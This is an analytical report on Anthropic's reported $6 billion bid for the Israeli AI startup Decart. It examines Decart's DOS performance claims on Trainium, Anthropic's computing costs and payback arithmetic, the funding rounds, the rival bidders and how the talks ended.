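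Two of the Trainium results, the fourfold increase in speed and the drop in delay from 40 to 10 milliseconds, are probably the same measurement expressed in two ways. Dean Leitersdorf told Calcalist that Decart had reached at most 26 frames per second on a GPU and was approaching 101 on Trainium. Those rates are equivalent to one frame every 38 milliseconds and one every 10. Four times the frames at half the cost per frame would mean that the Trainium hardware cost about twice as much per hour as the GPU hardware, and that each dollar produced twice as many frames.

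The comparison depends on which GPU Decart used, which it did not disclose. If it was a Hopper chip, Trainium3 was being compared with an older generation. Yotta Labs (2026) tested other diffusion models and found that Nvidia's newer B300 completed each step faster than Trainium3 on most of them, even though the Nvidia chips ran standard software and the Trainium chip ran a specially compiled version. The B300 was also the most expensive chip in the test.

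Decart's 80% figure is impressive, but Amazon reported in June 2026 that Odyssey, another startup that builds world models, had also reached 80% on Trainium3 with little help from Amazon's engineers. This weakens Decart's claim that only DOS can fully use modern AI hardware. It also suggests that the chip and the type of model partly explain Decart's result.

Amazon considers 40% to 50% utilization well optimized. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so software that performs the same calculations on the same chip can make a well-optimized training run at most 2 to 2.5 times as fast. To become ten times as efficient, a company would have to start at 10% utilization or less, do fewer calculations, or use lower-precision numbers. The early training claim may be true of a badly tuned program, but a leading AI lab could not expect the same gain.

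The hundredfold claim has a similar gap. If DOS runs eight times as fast on equal hardware, another factor of at least 12 must come from elsewhere, perhaps a smaller model, cheaper chips or an expensive baseline. Contrary Research lists the price of live use of Lucy 2.5 as $0.02 per second, or $72 an hour, which is 288 times the $0.25 an hour that Decart's engineers gave as the cost of generating video. This comparison doesn't settle whether the claim is true, because the price can include more than the cost of generating video, and the engineers may have meant a simpler model.

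### From video to language models

The 1,600 tokens per second that Decart claims is the only figure in the table about language models, and Decart did not specify the model, the chip or the number of users. If 1,600 is the total for many users on one chip, it is ordinary. In the earlier example, a 70-billion-parameter model on one Ironwood chip could in theory produce a total of 1,733 tokens per second for 48 users.

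If one user receives all 1,600 tokens per second, the result is much more impressive. Each token then takes 0.625 milliseconds, in which a Blackwell chip can read 5 GB. A 70-billion-parameter model fills 35 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, so its parameters would have to be spread over at least seven chips that exchange results almost instantly. A small model, or a method that produces several tokens per read, would make the speed easier to reach.

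Video results are an uncertain guide to language models because video models are usually limited by calculation speed and language models by the time it takes to read memory. In the 5-billion-parameter example, Trainium3 needs about 1 millisecond to read the parameters and 8 to do the calculations for one pass over a frame, because a single read serves 2,000 tokens. A language model of the same size writing for one user also needs 1 millisecond to read its parameters, but only 0.004 milliseconds to calculate. The video model can therefore reach 80% utilization, while the language model is limited by memory however good its kernels are, and batching narrows that gap without closing it.

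Decart could also design its own models around the chip, whereas reshaping a finished language model like Claude would mean retraining it. Sparse attention and 4-bit numbers would be riskier in Claude than in Lucy, because small errors matter less in video. A slightly wrong color disappears with the next frame, while a wrong character in a computer program can stop it from working.

Some of Decart's experience should carry over to language models. Lucy is a transformer, like a language model, and it keeps a key-value cache of earlier frames. Both kinds of model produce their output in sequence, so delays in starting kernels or exchanging data add up. Training is a closer match than inference, because a language model in training also processes many tokens for each read of its parameters. Orian Leitersdorf's 80% was a training figure, so it is more relevant to training Claude than to serving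 it. But a leading language model trains on thousands of chips that have to exchange results, and he did not say how many chips Decart had used.

Other companies had already tuned language models for Trainium. In the same series of talks, Joe Rowell of Poolside, which makes AI models for programming, said that his company normally writes kernels by hand for "the last 10% of performance". Anthropic was serving Claude on Trainium2 well before its negotiations with Decart, so DOS would have had to improve on code that engineers had already worked on.

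### Revenue and customers

Decart has not published how much DOS earns. זהוראי wrote that the company had revenue of tens of millions of dollars within a year of its founding. Contrary Research estimates only $1 million to $10 million at the time of the August 2025 funding round, and describes the early revenue as "millions of dollars". In May 2026 Decart claimed "significant revenue" from cloud providers and AI labs, without giving an amount.

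The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the higher one counts the full value of multi-year contracts. Decart's spending suggests the lowest estimates are too low. By mid-2025 it had used less than $10 million of the $153 million it had raised, according to Contrary Research, which also cites average pay of about $14,000 a month for AI specialists in Israel. At that rate, 60 specialists would cost about $10 million a year, before any spending on chips. Customers were probably covering a large part of Decart's costs.

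In September 2026 an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), *Anthropic 放弃 60 亿美元收购 Decart 交易*, reported that Decart's graphics and game models had no stable income. This is consistent with the reports of early revenue, because that revenue came from DOS. But the article later overstated its point by referring to a software company "without revenue". The site also labels the article as AI-generated, so it deserves little weight. Contrary Research likewise found that Decart had never made money from its consumer products. But Decart did charge developers to use Lucy, and from June 2026 it sold Oasis 3 to makers of self-driving vehicles. More than 100,000 developers had built on its models by then, though Contrary Research does not say how many were paying.

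Amazon is the only publicly named DOS customer, and each company paid the other. Dean Leitersdorf told Calcalist that Decart was one of the largest users of Amazon's AI chips, after Anthropic, and Amazon also sold access to Decart's models through its cloud. The amount Amazon paid for DOS is unknown. Decart has said that other cloud providers and AI labs license the software, but has not named them. Anthropic was probably not among them, since Globes suggested after the talks ended that Anthropic might still become a customer.

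## What cheaper computing would be worth to Anthropic

Computing is Anthropic's largest operating expense. Even a 2% saving would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but at that rate Anthropic would need many years to recover $6 billion.

### The computing bill

Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026, seven weeks after the news that it had left the talks. The company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion of this in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first.

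An amended filing on 2 November added Anthropic's third-quarter results, which showed an operating loss of $567 million. The company blamed the loss mainly on $2.0 billion of charges for a donation program and $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts. Short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to the passage quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

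The $5.0 billion is only part of the quarter's computing bill, but other figures give a rough upper limit for the whole. Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Excluding the donation charges, the increase was $4.9 billion. If all of that went on computing, the third-quarter computing bill was about $10.5 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because a growing company usually spends more on staff and marketing too.

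Anthropic's bills will grow much larger. By early November it had signed contracts worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, some lasting up to 20 years.

### Research and customer service

Anthropic spent less than a third of its first-half computing bill on serving customers and most of the rest on research and development, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives a consistent figure of $2.4 billion for the cost of the services Anthropic sold, about 27% of the computing bill. It also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but this is more than the entire computing bill, so it must include other research costs, such as salaries.

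The split does not exactly separate training from inference. Research includes small experiments and tests of unfinished models as well as training runs. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, the model writes huge numbers of answers and the developer rewards the good ones. Writing those answers is inference, even though no customer sees them.

Serving customers is already very profitable. *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, 许's Chinese summary of a discussion among analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports the firm's estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference is 85%. That matches the filing, where the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers is about 15% of first-half revenue of $16.3 billion. The larger potential saving was therefore in research, which suited Decart, whose best public result on Trainium came from training.

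### Chips from four makers

Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Its largest contracts show where most of its future capacity will come from. The table is based on the assumption that the Google and Amazon cloud contracts are for each company's own chips, although both also rent out Nvidia's.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
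| Google Cloud | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033, owed regardless of use |
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161 billion | Five-year leases |
| Amazon | Trainium | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036, owed regardless of use |
| Microsoft | GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033, owed regardless of use |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029, cancellable from early 2027 on 90 days' notice |

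*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the three cloud minimums, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives the Broadcom figure, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the remaining terms. Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity delivered between 2028 and 2031.

About half of the money in the table is for Google's TPUs, the chips for which Decart has published the least evidence. If DOS saved 10% on Trainium and Nvidia chips but nothing on TPUs, the saving across all these contracts would be about 5%. Anthropic signed some of the contracts after the talks ended, so the proportions its managers saw in August were probably different.

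Software that works across different makes of chip is useful because the cheapest chip for a job changes. Suppose a job costs $100 million a month on one chip and would cost $80 million on another. If moving it takes six months of programming, Anthropic pays $120 million more than if it could switch at once. If software cut the move to one month, the extra cost would be $20 million. *Anthropic Reportedly Eyes $6 Billion Deal For Nvidia-Backed Decart AI* (International Business Times, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that DOS makes such moves easier.

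Portability also gives a buyer some protection from its suppliers and a better position to negotiate with them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic in AI, and Anthropic warned in the S-1 that they could put their own computing needs first.

But Anthropic had already solved much of this problem. According to Forlini, Anthropic has a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns work to different chips and clouds, and building it took "years of significant investment". DOS would have been worth more to a company that used only Nvidia chips and wanted to switch to others.

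### The payback calculation

The simplest test of the price is how long the savings would take to cover it:

years to recover the price = 6 ÷ (annual computing cost in billions × fraction saved)

Multiplying the second-quarter bill by four gives an annual cost of $22.4 billion. The same calculation with the upper limit for the third quarter gives $42 billion. If DOS had helped only with serving customers, the relevant annual cost would be $4.8 billion, twice the first-half figure of $2.4 billion.

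| Fraction saved | Speedup needed | Payback on $22.4 billion | Payback on $42 billion | Payback on $4.8 billion (serving only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 13.4 years | 7.1 years | 62.5 years |
| 10% | 1.11 times | 2.7 years | 1.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 30% | 1.43 times | 11 months | 6 months | 4.2 years |

The purchase looks good if it would have cut Anthropic's total computing costs by 10%, but poor if it would have cut them by only 2%. At 2%, Anthropic would go through several generations of chips before the savings covered the price, and each new generation makes part of the old tuning obsolete. To recover $6 billion within two years, Anthropic would have needed to save 13% of the $22.4 billion annual bill or 7% of the $42 billion annual bill.

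The formula holds the computing bill constant, so it understates the purchase's value. Anthropic's computing costs almost quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If they started at $22.4 billion and only doubled each year, a 2% saving would be worth $0.45 billion in the first year, $0.9 billion in the second, $1.8 billion in the third and $3.6 billion in the fourth. The payback time would fall from 13.4 years to 3.8 if Decart's engineers kept finding the same percentage saving on every new chip and model.

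Other omissions make the deal look better than it would have been. Decart's engineers would have needed time to learn Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic's engineers would have had to stop other work to help them. If this delayed the savings by a year, every figure in the table would rise by a year. The formula also leaves out the salaries of Decart's staff and the return that $6 billion could have earned elsewhere.

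### Savings on contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel

Faster software does not automatically lower Anthropic's computing bill, because the company owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it leaves the chips idle. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Under those contracts, faster software gives Anthropic more computing for the same money.

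To save cash, Anthropic would have to give up capacity or avoid buying it. The short-term contracts are the obvious ones to cut, and because they cost more per chip, each chip dropped would save more than the average chip costs. Suppose half of a $10 billion quarterly bill buys short-term capacity at one and a half times the long-term price. If Anthropic needed 10% fewer chips and gave up only short-term ones, it would save $1.25 billion, or 12.5% of the bill. The SpaceXAI contracts, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, could also shrink, but not before spring 2027.

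A company short of chips would probably keep them all and use the extra output, which could be worth much more than the cost saving. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter. If it had been turning customers away, and better software had let the same chips answer 10% more requests at the same prices, revenue could have risen by up to $1.2 billion a quarter, or $4.6 billion a year. A 10% cut in the cost of serving existing customers would save only about $0.5 billion a year.

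The higher figure depends on unmet demand and stable prices. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic could also have served more customers by moving chips from research, though this would have slowed work on its next models. In that case, the benefit of DOS would have been faster research, which is much harder to value in dollars.

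### Anthropic's own software as the baseline

All these savings depend on how efficient Anthropic's software already was. Suppose an untuned program takes 100 hours of chip time, Anthropic's engineers have cut it to 40, and Decart could cut it to 36. Decart could truthfully advertise a 2.8-fold speedup over the untuned program, but Anthropic would save only 4 hours out of 40, or 10%. Decart's claim of a hundredfold cost reduction is therefore almost no help in estimating what Anthropic would have gained.

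For training, utilization is a more useful comparison. If Decart could reach its reported 80% on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic was at 50%, the same work would take 37.5% less chip time. If Anthropic was already at 70%, the saving would be 12.5%. Decart's engineers could have measured the saving during due diligence by trying their software on some of Anthropic's real work, but it is not known whether they did.

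The public evidence about Anthropic's performance engineering is mostly indirect. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 40 cents in early 2025. Better software may have contributed, but Anthropic attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to. A company can improve this ratio without better software, by filling idle chips or selling a better model at a higher price.

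SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's inference revenue per megawatt of power rose from about $16 million to more than $60 million in a year. Its analysts credited newer hardware, better systems and more capable models together, so the share due to software is unknown. One of them, Jordan Nanos, considered Anthropic's use of four kinds of chip an important advantage, because the company with the best software benefits from new hardware first. His reasoning supports acquiring a team like Decart's, but it also suggests that Anthropic already had a good software team.

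The reported plan to put Decart's staff in Anthropic's inference and performance division also suggests that only some of what they knew would have been new to Anthropic, since engineers there were already doing similar work.

### Licensing, hiring or building

Anthropic did not have to buy Decart to get more efficient software. Decart already licensed DOS, and a license would have let Anthropic test it on part of its work and stop paying if the gains were small. At a hypothetical $500 million a year, the fees would take 12 years to reach $6 billion. But to tune a model closely, Decart's engineers would have to know how it is built, which AI companies guard carefully, and Decart could sell what it learned about the chips to Anthropic's rivals. A competitor could also buy Decart and change the terms of the license.

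Hiring engineers one at a time looks far cheaper than buying Decart, but few people can do this work, and new hires would not have Decart's code or its team's experience of working together. With a little over a hundred employees, Decart would have cost nearly $60 million per person. The same $6 billion would pay a hundred specialists $5 million a year each for 12 years. Anthropic had paid a similar price per person before, when it bought a team of fewer than ten people for $400 million, or over $40 million each.

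钛媒体 (TMTPost) argued that buying specialists was the fastest way to achieve gains that would otherwise take years of internal research. But it also acknowledged that Anthropic might have found Decart's technology less distinctive than expected, or cheaper to reproduce.

The payback formula can show how much the time saved is worth. Suppose DOS would have saved 10% immediately, and Anthropic's own engineers could reach the same 10% in two years. Buying Decart would then gain Anthropic only two years of savings. Those savings would total $4.5 billion on a bill of $22.4 billion a year, which is less than the $6 billion price, and $8.4 billion on a bill of $42 billion a year, which is more. If Anthropic's engineers needed only one year, the purchase would lose money in both cases. The table of payback times therefore overstates the deal's value, because it counts savings that Anthropic might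 have achieved anyway.

### Kernels written by AI

Anthropic also makes one of the leading AI systems for programming, which could do some of the work. Fast kernels are much harder to write than ordinary software, but AI systems can now write them.

*AVO*, a 2026 Nvidia study, tested AI on one of the hardest targets, the attention kernel for Blackwell chips. An AI agent repeatedly changed the code, checked that the results were still correct, measured the speed, and used what it learned to choose the next change. After seven days without human help, its best kernels were up to 3.5% faster than those in Nvidia's own library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. The agent then needed only 30 minutes to adapt them to grouped-query attention, a variant in which several parts of the calculation share one cache. The adapted kernels were up to 7.0% faster than Nvidia's and up to 9.3% faster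 than FlashAttention-4.

Specialists had already spent years on these kernels, so the result is strong evidence that AI can compete with scarce engineers. The savings for a whole model would be smaller, because the percentages are the best results across the test cases and apply only to attention. If attention takes a fifth of the running time, making it 10.5% faster speeds up the whole model by about 1.9%.

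Agarwal and colleagues expected a gain of similar size, 1.3%, from AI-written kernels. On a $22.4 billion bill, that would be worth about $290 million a year. This is far more than a week of an AI agent's work costs, but it would not justify a $6 billion purchase if Decart could add nothing else.

Both studies concern single kernels. The biggest savings come from larger changes, such as redesigning a model around a chip or scheduling work across thousands of chips, and human specialists may keep their advantage longer there. But Anthropic had reason to expect that advantage to shrink. Rijo found a warning in Anthropic's amended filing that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If Claude was about to speed up Anthropic's research that much, two years of in-house kernel work could take much less time, and a head start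 bought from Decart would be worth less.

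## The August sale process and the $6 billion price

Decart's owners judged offers against what investors had recently paid for its shares, regardless of how much its software might have saved a buyer. Decart's valuation had risen fortyfold in less than two years, according to *בחרו באנתרופיק*, an analysis for Globes (גלעד, 2026).

### Four funding rounds

A startup's valuation is based on the price investors pay for a small part of it. If they pay $300 million for new shares that make up 7.5% of the company, the whole company is valued at $4 billion, even though nobody has offered to buy the other 92.5% at that price.

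Sequoia Capital led Decart's first funding round, and Benchmark led the second a month later, according to Calcalist's *Israeli AI startup Decart nearing $6 billion sale, Musk’s SpaceX circling*. Israel National News reports that the third round raised $100 million. Radical Ventures led the fourth in May 2026, when Nvidia became a shareholder.

| Round | Amount raised | Valuation | Part of Decart sold | Value of each $1 invested at a $6 billion sale |
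|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $21 million | About $100 million (implied) | 21% | $51 |
| A month later | $25 million | About $500 million | 5% | $10.70 |
| August 2025 | $100 million | $3.1 billion | 3.2% | $1.80 |
| May 2026 | $300 million | Nearly $4 billion | 7.5% | $1.50 |

The first valuation is the least certain because it is inferred from a fortyfold rise to $4 billion. The last two columns assume that each valuation includes the new money and that investors bought only new shares. Under those assumptions, each later round slightly reduces the earlier investors' stakes.

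### What $6 billion meant for the owners

At $6 billion, Decart's newest investors, who had bought in at a $4 billion valuation, would have gained 50% in about three months. The price per employee would have risen from about $40 million to $60 million. Decart's annual revenue was still in the tens of millions of dollars, so the buyer would have paid more than 60 times sales.

The founders still owned about 64% of Decart, according to industry estimates in Globes' *Anthropic acquisition to make Decart founders billionaires* (2026). This is plausible, if a little high. The funding rounds would have left about 67% for the founders and employees, and startups usually give employees more than the remaining 3%.

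At $6 billion, the founders' 64% would have been worth $3.84 billion before tax, or $1.28 billion each if they held equal stakes. Together they could have owed up to 35% in Israeli tax, about $1.3 billion. The tax lawyer Racheli Guz-Lavi told Globes that founders who receive shares can, under certain conditions, postpone the tax until they sell them.

Globes' *What Anthropic seeks in Israel's Decart* reported that Decart's founders and investors had realized they needed to sell, because the company was struggling to earn stable revenue from its graphics models while spending tens of millions of dollars on renting computing power. Since Decart had recently raised $300 million, doubts about whether it could grow into a $4 billion company on its own are a more likely explanation than a shortage of cash. Calcalist's *Why Anthropic is willing to pay $6 billion for Decart* noted that Decart earned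 its money mostly from individual projects and had no lasting commercial model.

### The companies named as buyers

News of the sale broke on 10 August, three days before Bloomberg named Anthropic. Calcalist reported that Decart had been close to a deal with Nvidia when "another giant international player" appeared, and that the founders had chosen the newcomer. Calcalist could not identify the newcomer, but several people in the industry guessed SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. It also mentioned Amazon and the cloud company Nebius, citing unspecified "estimates".

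On the same day, Globes' *Israeli AI co Decart mulls $5b exit* reported that Decart had received offers of about $5 billion, one of them probably from Nvidia. Some of the article's sources doubted that anyone wanted to buy Decart, given its low sales and frequent product changes. They thought its engineers were more likely than its products to attract a buyer.

On 16 August, Calcalist's *Anthropic closes in on $7 billion Decart deal after beating Nvidia* mentioned Google and reported that Decart had hired Catalyst, a small investment bank, to advise on the sale.

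| Company | How far it reportedly got | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Exchanging advanced drafts of an agreement | Calcalist, 16 August |
| Nvidia | Close to an agreement before the talks ended | Calcalist, 10 August |
| Amazon | Considering a bid | Simply Wall St, 14 August |
| SpaceX | Had considered a purchase earlier and might return | Calcalist, 16 August |
| Google | Might look into a bid | Calcalist, 16 August |
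| Nebius | Interested | Calcalist, 10 August |

In these reports, only Anthropic and Nvidia negotiated seriously. The August evidence of Amazon's interest was weak, and Calcalist itself noted that Amazon had historically been reluctant to pay very large sums for other companies. Amazon did reach a deal with Decart in November, for a reported $7.5 billion.

The case for SpaceX was mostly circumstantial. Musk had posted "wow" after trying Oasis in 2024, and Calcalist reported that he and Dean Leitersdorf had stayed in regular contact. Shaun Maguire, the Sequoia partner who backed Decart from its first round, is also close to Musk. Other outlets soon stated the guess more firmly. NEWSru.co.il's *"Калькалист": израильский стартап Decart отказал NVIDIA ради "более крупного инвестора"* (2026) said the article named SpaceX the most likely buyer. Doan and colleagues described it as a report that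 Decart was in talks with SpaceX, and added that Musk had called the report "fake news". His denial doesn't rule out that SpaceX had looked at Decart earlier.

The claim about Google grew in a similar way. On 16 August, Google was described only as a company that news of the sale might attract. A day later, *כשאילון מאסק אמר "וואו"* (שחף, 2026), an article for the Israeli news site Ynet, listed Google among the participants in the race to buy Decart.

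### How the Nvidia talks ended

Accounts differ on who ended the talks with Nvidia. Calcalist reported that Decart halted them after Anthropic made its offer, and Globes wrote in September that the founders had rejected Nvidia. Simply Wall St, in an item about Amazon's shares, wrote that Nvidia had "exited" the talks, but it gave no source, so the Israeli newspapers' account is better supported. That account may still be one-sided, because people close to Decart would rather say Decart refused Nvidia than that Nvidia lost interest. Nvidia later declined to reopen the talks, which fits both versions.

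IntelliNews' *Anthropic joins race to acquire Israel's Decart AI for $6bn* (2026) adds that Nvidia's talks had been exclusive. However, IntelliNews credits Calcalist for its account of the talks, and Calcalist's English articles do not mention exclusivity. If Decart had signed an exclusivity agreement, it could not have negotiated with Anthropic until the agreement expired, often after a month or two. Nvidia could have chosen not to renew it, and both companies could then have said that they ended the talks.

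Calcalist also changed its account of the offers. On 10 August it wrote that the Nvidia talks had collapsed after "higher offers emerged", but six days later it believed that Nvidia had offered more than Anthropic. Globes also put Nvidia's offer higher, at $7 billion to $8 billion. Nvidia may have raised its offer after a rival appeared, or Calcalist's first sources may have been wrong.

Calcalist suggested that Nvidia could offer more partly because it already owned shares in Decart. A buyer does get back the part of the price paid for its own shares, but Nvidia's stake was small. Even if Nvidia had supplied the entire $300 million raised in May, it would have owned 7.5% of Decart and recovered about $0.56 billion of a $7.5 billion price. At least six other investors took part in that round, so the actual amount must have been much lower.

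### Why the founders preferred Anthropic

The founders and Sequoia believed Anthropic was the best company to take Decart into its next stage, according to Calcalist. Nvidia already had a large business in Israel, and Decart would have become one more team within it. Anthropic had no development center there, so Decart would have become the base for its Israeli operations. This mattered to Dean Leitersdorf, who had often said he wanted to put Israel on the AI map. חזני ושולמן (2026), in *לקראת חתימת הסכם*, the Hebrew version of Calcalist's report, wrote that Anthropic's absence from Israel appealed to Decart's shareholders too.

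Shahaf reported that a promise from Anthropic had decided the contest. According to the article, Anthropic intended to move a significant part of its activity to Israel and put Decart's teams at the center of its effort to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

There are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic promised this much. Bloomberg's sources expected Decart's team to join the inference and performance division, which has a narrower role than the one Ynet described. In September, Globes reported that Anthropic had wanted Decart's leading staff to move to California. Anthropic may have changed its plans during the talks, or people on Decart's side may have described a hope as a promise.

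The founders also expected to make more money from Anthropic's lower offer. Globes reported that Anthropic had set a limit of $6 billion and would pay only a few hundred million dollars of it in cash. The rest would be in shares, which Decart's owners expected to rise because investors were talking of a $2 trillion valuation at Anthropic's IPO. גלעד (2026) adds in *אמזון או אנתרופיק* that the IPO could have allowed the founders to sell their shares for cash.

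### How payment in shares changes an offer

Suppose Anthropic had offered $0.5 billion in cash and $5.5 billion in shares, using the share price from its $965 billion funding round. If the number of shares was fixed, the offer would later have been worth:

value = 0.5 + 5.5 × (later share price ÷ original share price)

The table assumes a constant number of Anthropic shares, so the share price changes in proportion to the company's valuation.

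| Anthropic's later valuation | Change in share price | Value of the offer | Founders' 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | −48% | $3.3 billion | $2.1 billion |
| $965 billion | None | $6.0 billion | $3.8 billion |
| $1.23 trillion | +27% | $7.5 billion | $4.8 billion |
| $2 trillion | +107% | $11.9 billion | $7.6 billion |

If Nvidia's offer was $7.5 billion in cash, Anthropic's would have been worth more once Anthropic's shares rose 27%. If Anthropic's valuation had reached $2 trillion, its offer would have been worth more than 1.5 times Nvidia's. But if the valuation had fallen to $500 billion, the founders would have received less than half of what Nvidia was offering. Gilad called choosing Anthropic over Nvidia a gamble.

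The odds depended on the share price that the two companies would have used, which remains unknown. If Anthropic had priced its shares at the hoped-for $2 trillion valuation, Decart's owners would have received less than half as many shares as at $965 billion. The IPO would then have had to reach $2 trillion for the offer to be worth $6 billion, and at $965 billion the offer would have been worth only $3.2 billion.

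When the founders could sell their shares also mattered. After an IPO, a lock-up usually prevents shareholders from selling for several months, and the price can fall before then. Some purchase agreements protect the seller by promising a fixed dollar value instead of a fixed number of shares, but this protection normally ends when the deal closes.

Paying in shares would have saved Anthropic cash while its computing bills were enormous. But if Anthropic's valuation had then doubled, the shares it gave Decart's owners would have been worth about $11 billion, so DOS would have had to save much more to justify the price.

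### The $6 billion and $7 billion reports

The Israeli and American reports gave several different prices within eight days.

| Date | Source | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Globes | Offers of about $5 billion |
| 10 August | Calcalist | $6 billion to $7 billion |
| 13 August | Doan and colleagues (Bloomberg) | About $6 billion |
| 13 August | Globes | $5 billion or $6 billion |
| 13 August | Calcalist | $6 billion |
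| 16 August | Calcalist | About $7 billion |
| 16 August | Globes | At most $6 billion |
| 17 August | שחף (Ynet) | $7 billion |

Globes reported a $6 billion limit on the same day that Calcalist reported $7 billion, and Bloomberg was still giving $6 billion when the talks ended in September. These reports don't fit the account in The Jewish Press' *Israeli AI Startup Decart Nears $7 Billion Sale to Anthropic* (2026), in which the reported price rose from $6 billion to $7 billion as the talks advanced.

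The $7 billion figure has less independent support than the table suggests, because Ynet also published Calcalist's report. Calcalist's sources were also too optimistic about timing. On 10 August they expected a signing within a week, and by 16 August they expected one within about a month. The 16 August article described $7 billion as "roughly 50%" above Decart's last valuation, but the premium would have been 75%. Three days earlier, Calcalist had correctly used the same percentage for the $6 billion price.

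The two prices could describe the same offer if the sources valued Anthropic's shares differently. In the example above, the shares would have to be worth 18% more than in the last funding round for the offer to reach $7 billion. But Calcalist reported that private trades valued Anthropic at around $1 trillion, which would raise the offer only to about $6.2 billion. The $6 billion price is therefore better supported, though Calcalist may have heard of a higher proposal that Anthropic never accepted.

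### Anthropic's other acquisitions of 2026

Decart would have been Anthropic's fifth acquisition of the year, according to Dina, who counted at least four smaller ones without naming them. Even if each of the four had cost $400 million, as much as Anthropic's largest known purchase, they would have totaled $1.6 billion, just over a quarter of Decart's price.

Other technology companies were making far larger purchases. SpaceX had bought the AI coding company Cursor for $60 billion, and Google had paid $32 billion for Wiz, an Israeli security company. Decart's price was unusual mainly for Anthropic. The deal would also have required Anthropic to take on about a hundred people in Israel, where it had no office. Globes reported that Anthropic had until then served Israeli customers mainly through sales staff in Ireland.

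## How the talks ended and the explanations offered

Bloomberg first reported Anthropic's withdrawal on the evening of Monday, 7 September, US time, which was already Tuesday in Israel. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to The Standard's *Anthropic decides not to pursue acquisition of Decart AI*. Nobody involved has said why Anthropic withdrew. The Next Web's *Anthropic has walked away from its $6bn Decart deal, Bloomberg reports* noted that the reporting did not establish whether the price or something in the inspection was the reason. Within hours, Israeli newspapers offered explanations, most of which were guesses.

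### How far the two companies had got

The evidence for a letter of intent is weaker than the evidence for due diligence. Globes attributed both to Bloomberg in an article on the afternoon of 8 September, but Ynetnews, The Next Web, The Jerusalem Post and a shorter Globes report from that morning all retold Bloomberg's story without mentioning a letter. The summary above Gilad's original Hebrew version of the afternoon article refers to an "agreement in principle", which could mean a signed letter or something looser.

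In mid-August, when the two sides were exchanging drafts of the final contract, חזני and שולמן reported that a deal by early September was considered likely, though people close to the talks stressed that nobody had signed. Bloomberg's first story had included a similar warning.

Globes concluded that Anthropic could leave without paying Decart a penalty or compensation. This inference is reasonable given how such letters usually work, but Globes did not claim to have seen the letter.

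### Which parts of a letter of intent are binding

Although a letter of intent does not oblige anyone to complete the purchase, a few of its terms usually bind both sides from the day they sign:

- Confidentiality: the buyer may use what it learns only to judge the purchase, and has to return or destroy the documents if it leaves.
- Exclusivity: the seller may not negotiate with other buyers for a fixed period.
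- Costs: each side pays its own lawyers and advisers, whatever happens.

Exclusivity mostly protects the buyer, which spends money on the inspection and does not want a rival to outbid it in the meantime. The seller takes a larger risk, because other buyers may lose interest while they wait, and Decart had already given up its talks with Nvidia. No published account of the Anthropic talks mentions an exclusivity clause. Such a clause would explain why Amazon, which was reportedly weighing a bid on 14 August, seems to have begun negotiating only in late September, but Amazon may just have been slow.

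Some letters also commit both sides to negotiate in good faith. Courts in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, have awarded damages against companies that broke this promise, for example by demanding terms very different from the letter's. A buyer that leaves because it dislikes what it found in the inspection faces little risk under this rule. If Decart's letter contained such a promise, a drastic new demand late in the talks would have been riskier for Anthropic.

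### What due diligence examines

A buyer inspects much more than a software company's software. The table lists the usual areas of inspection, with a question that Decart's public record would have raised in each. None of these questions is a reported finding.

| Area | What the buyer checks | An obvious question about Decart |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Whether the software performs as advertised on the buyer's own work | How much could DOS speed up models that Anthropic's engineers had already tuned? |
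| Ownership | Whether staff and contractors have signed over their rights, and which open-source code the product contains | Did Decart own all the code in DOS? |
| Contracts | Whether customers can leave if the company changes hands | Would cloud providers and rival AI labs keep licensing DOS from Anthropic? |
| Finances | Whether bank records and signed contracts support the stated revenue | Was the revenue closer to $1 million or to tens of millions of dollars a year? |
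| Legal position | Lawsuits, taxes, and rights to the data used in training | What footage did Decart use to train Oasis, which imitates Minecraft? |
| Staff | Which people the product depends on, and whether they will stay | Would the founders and engineers move if Anthropic asked them to? |

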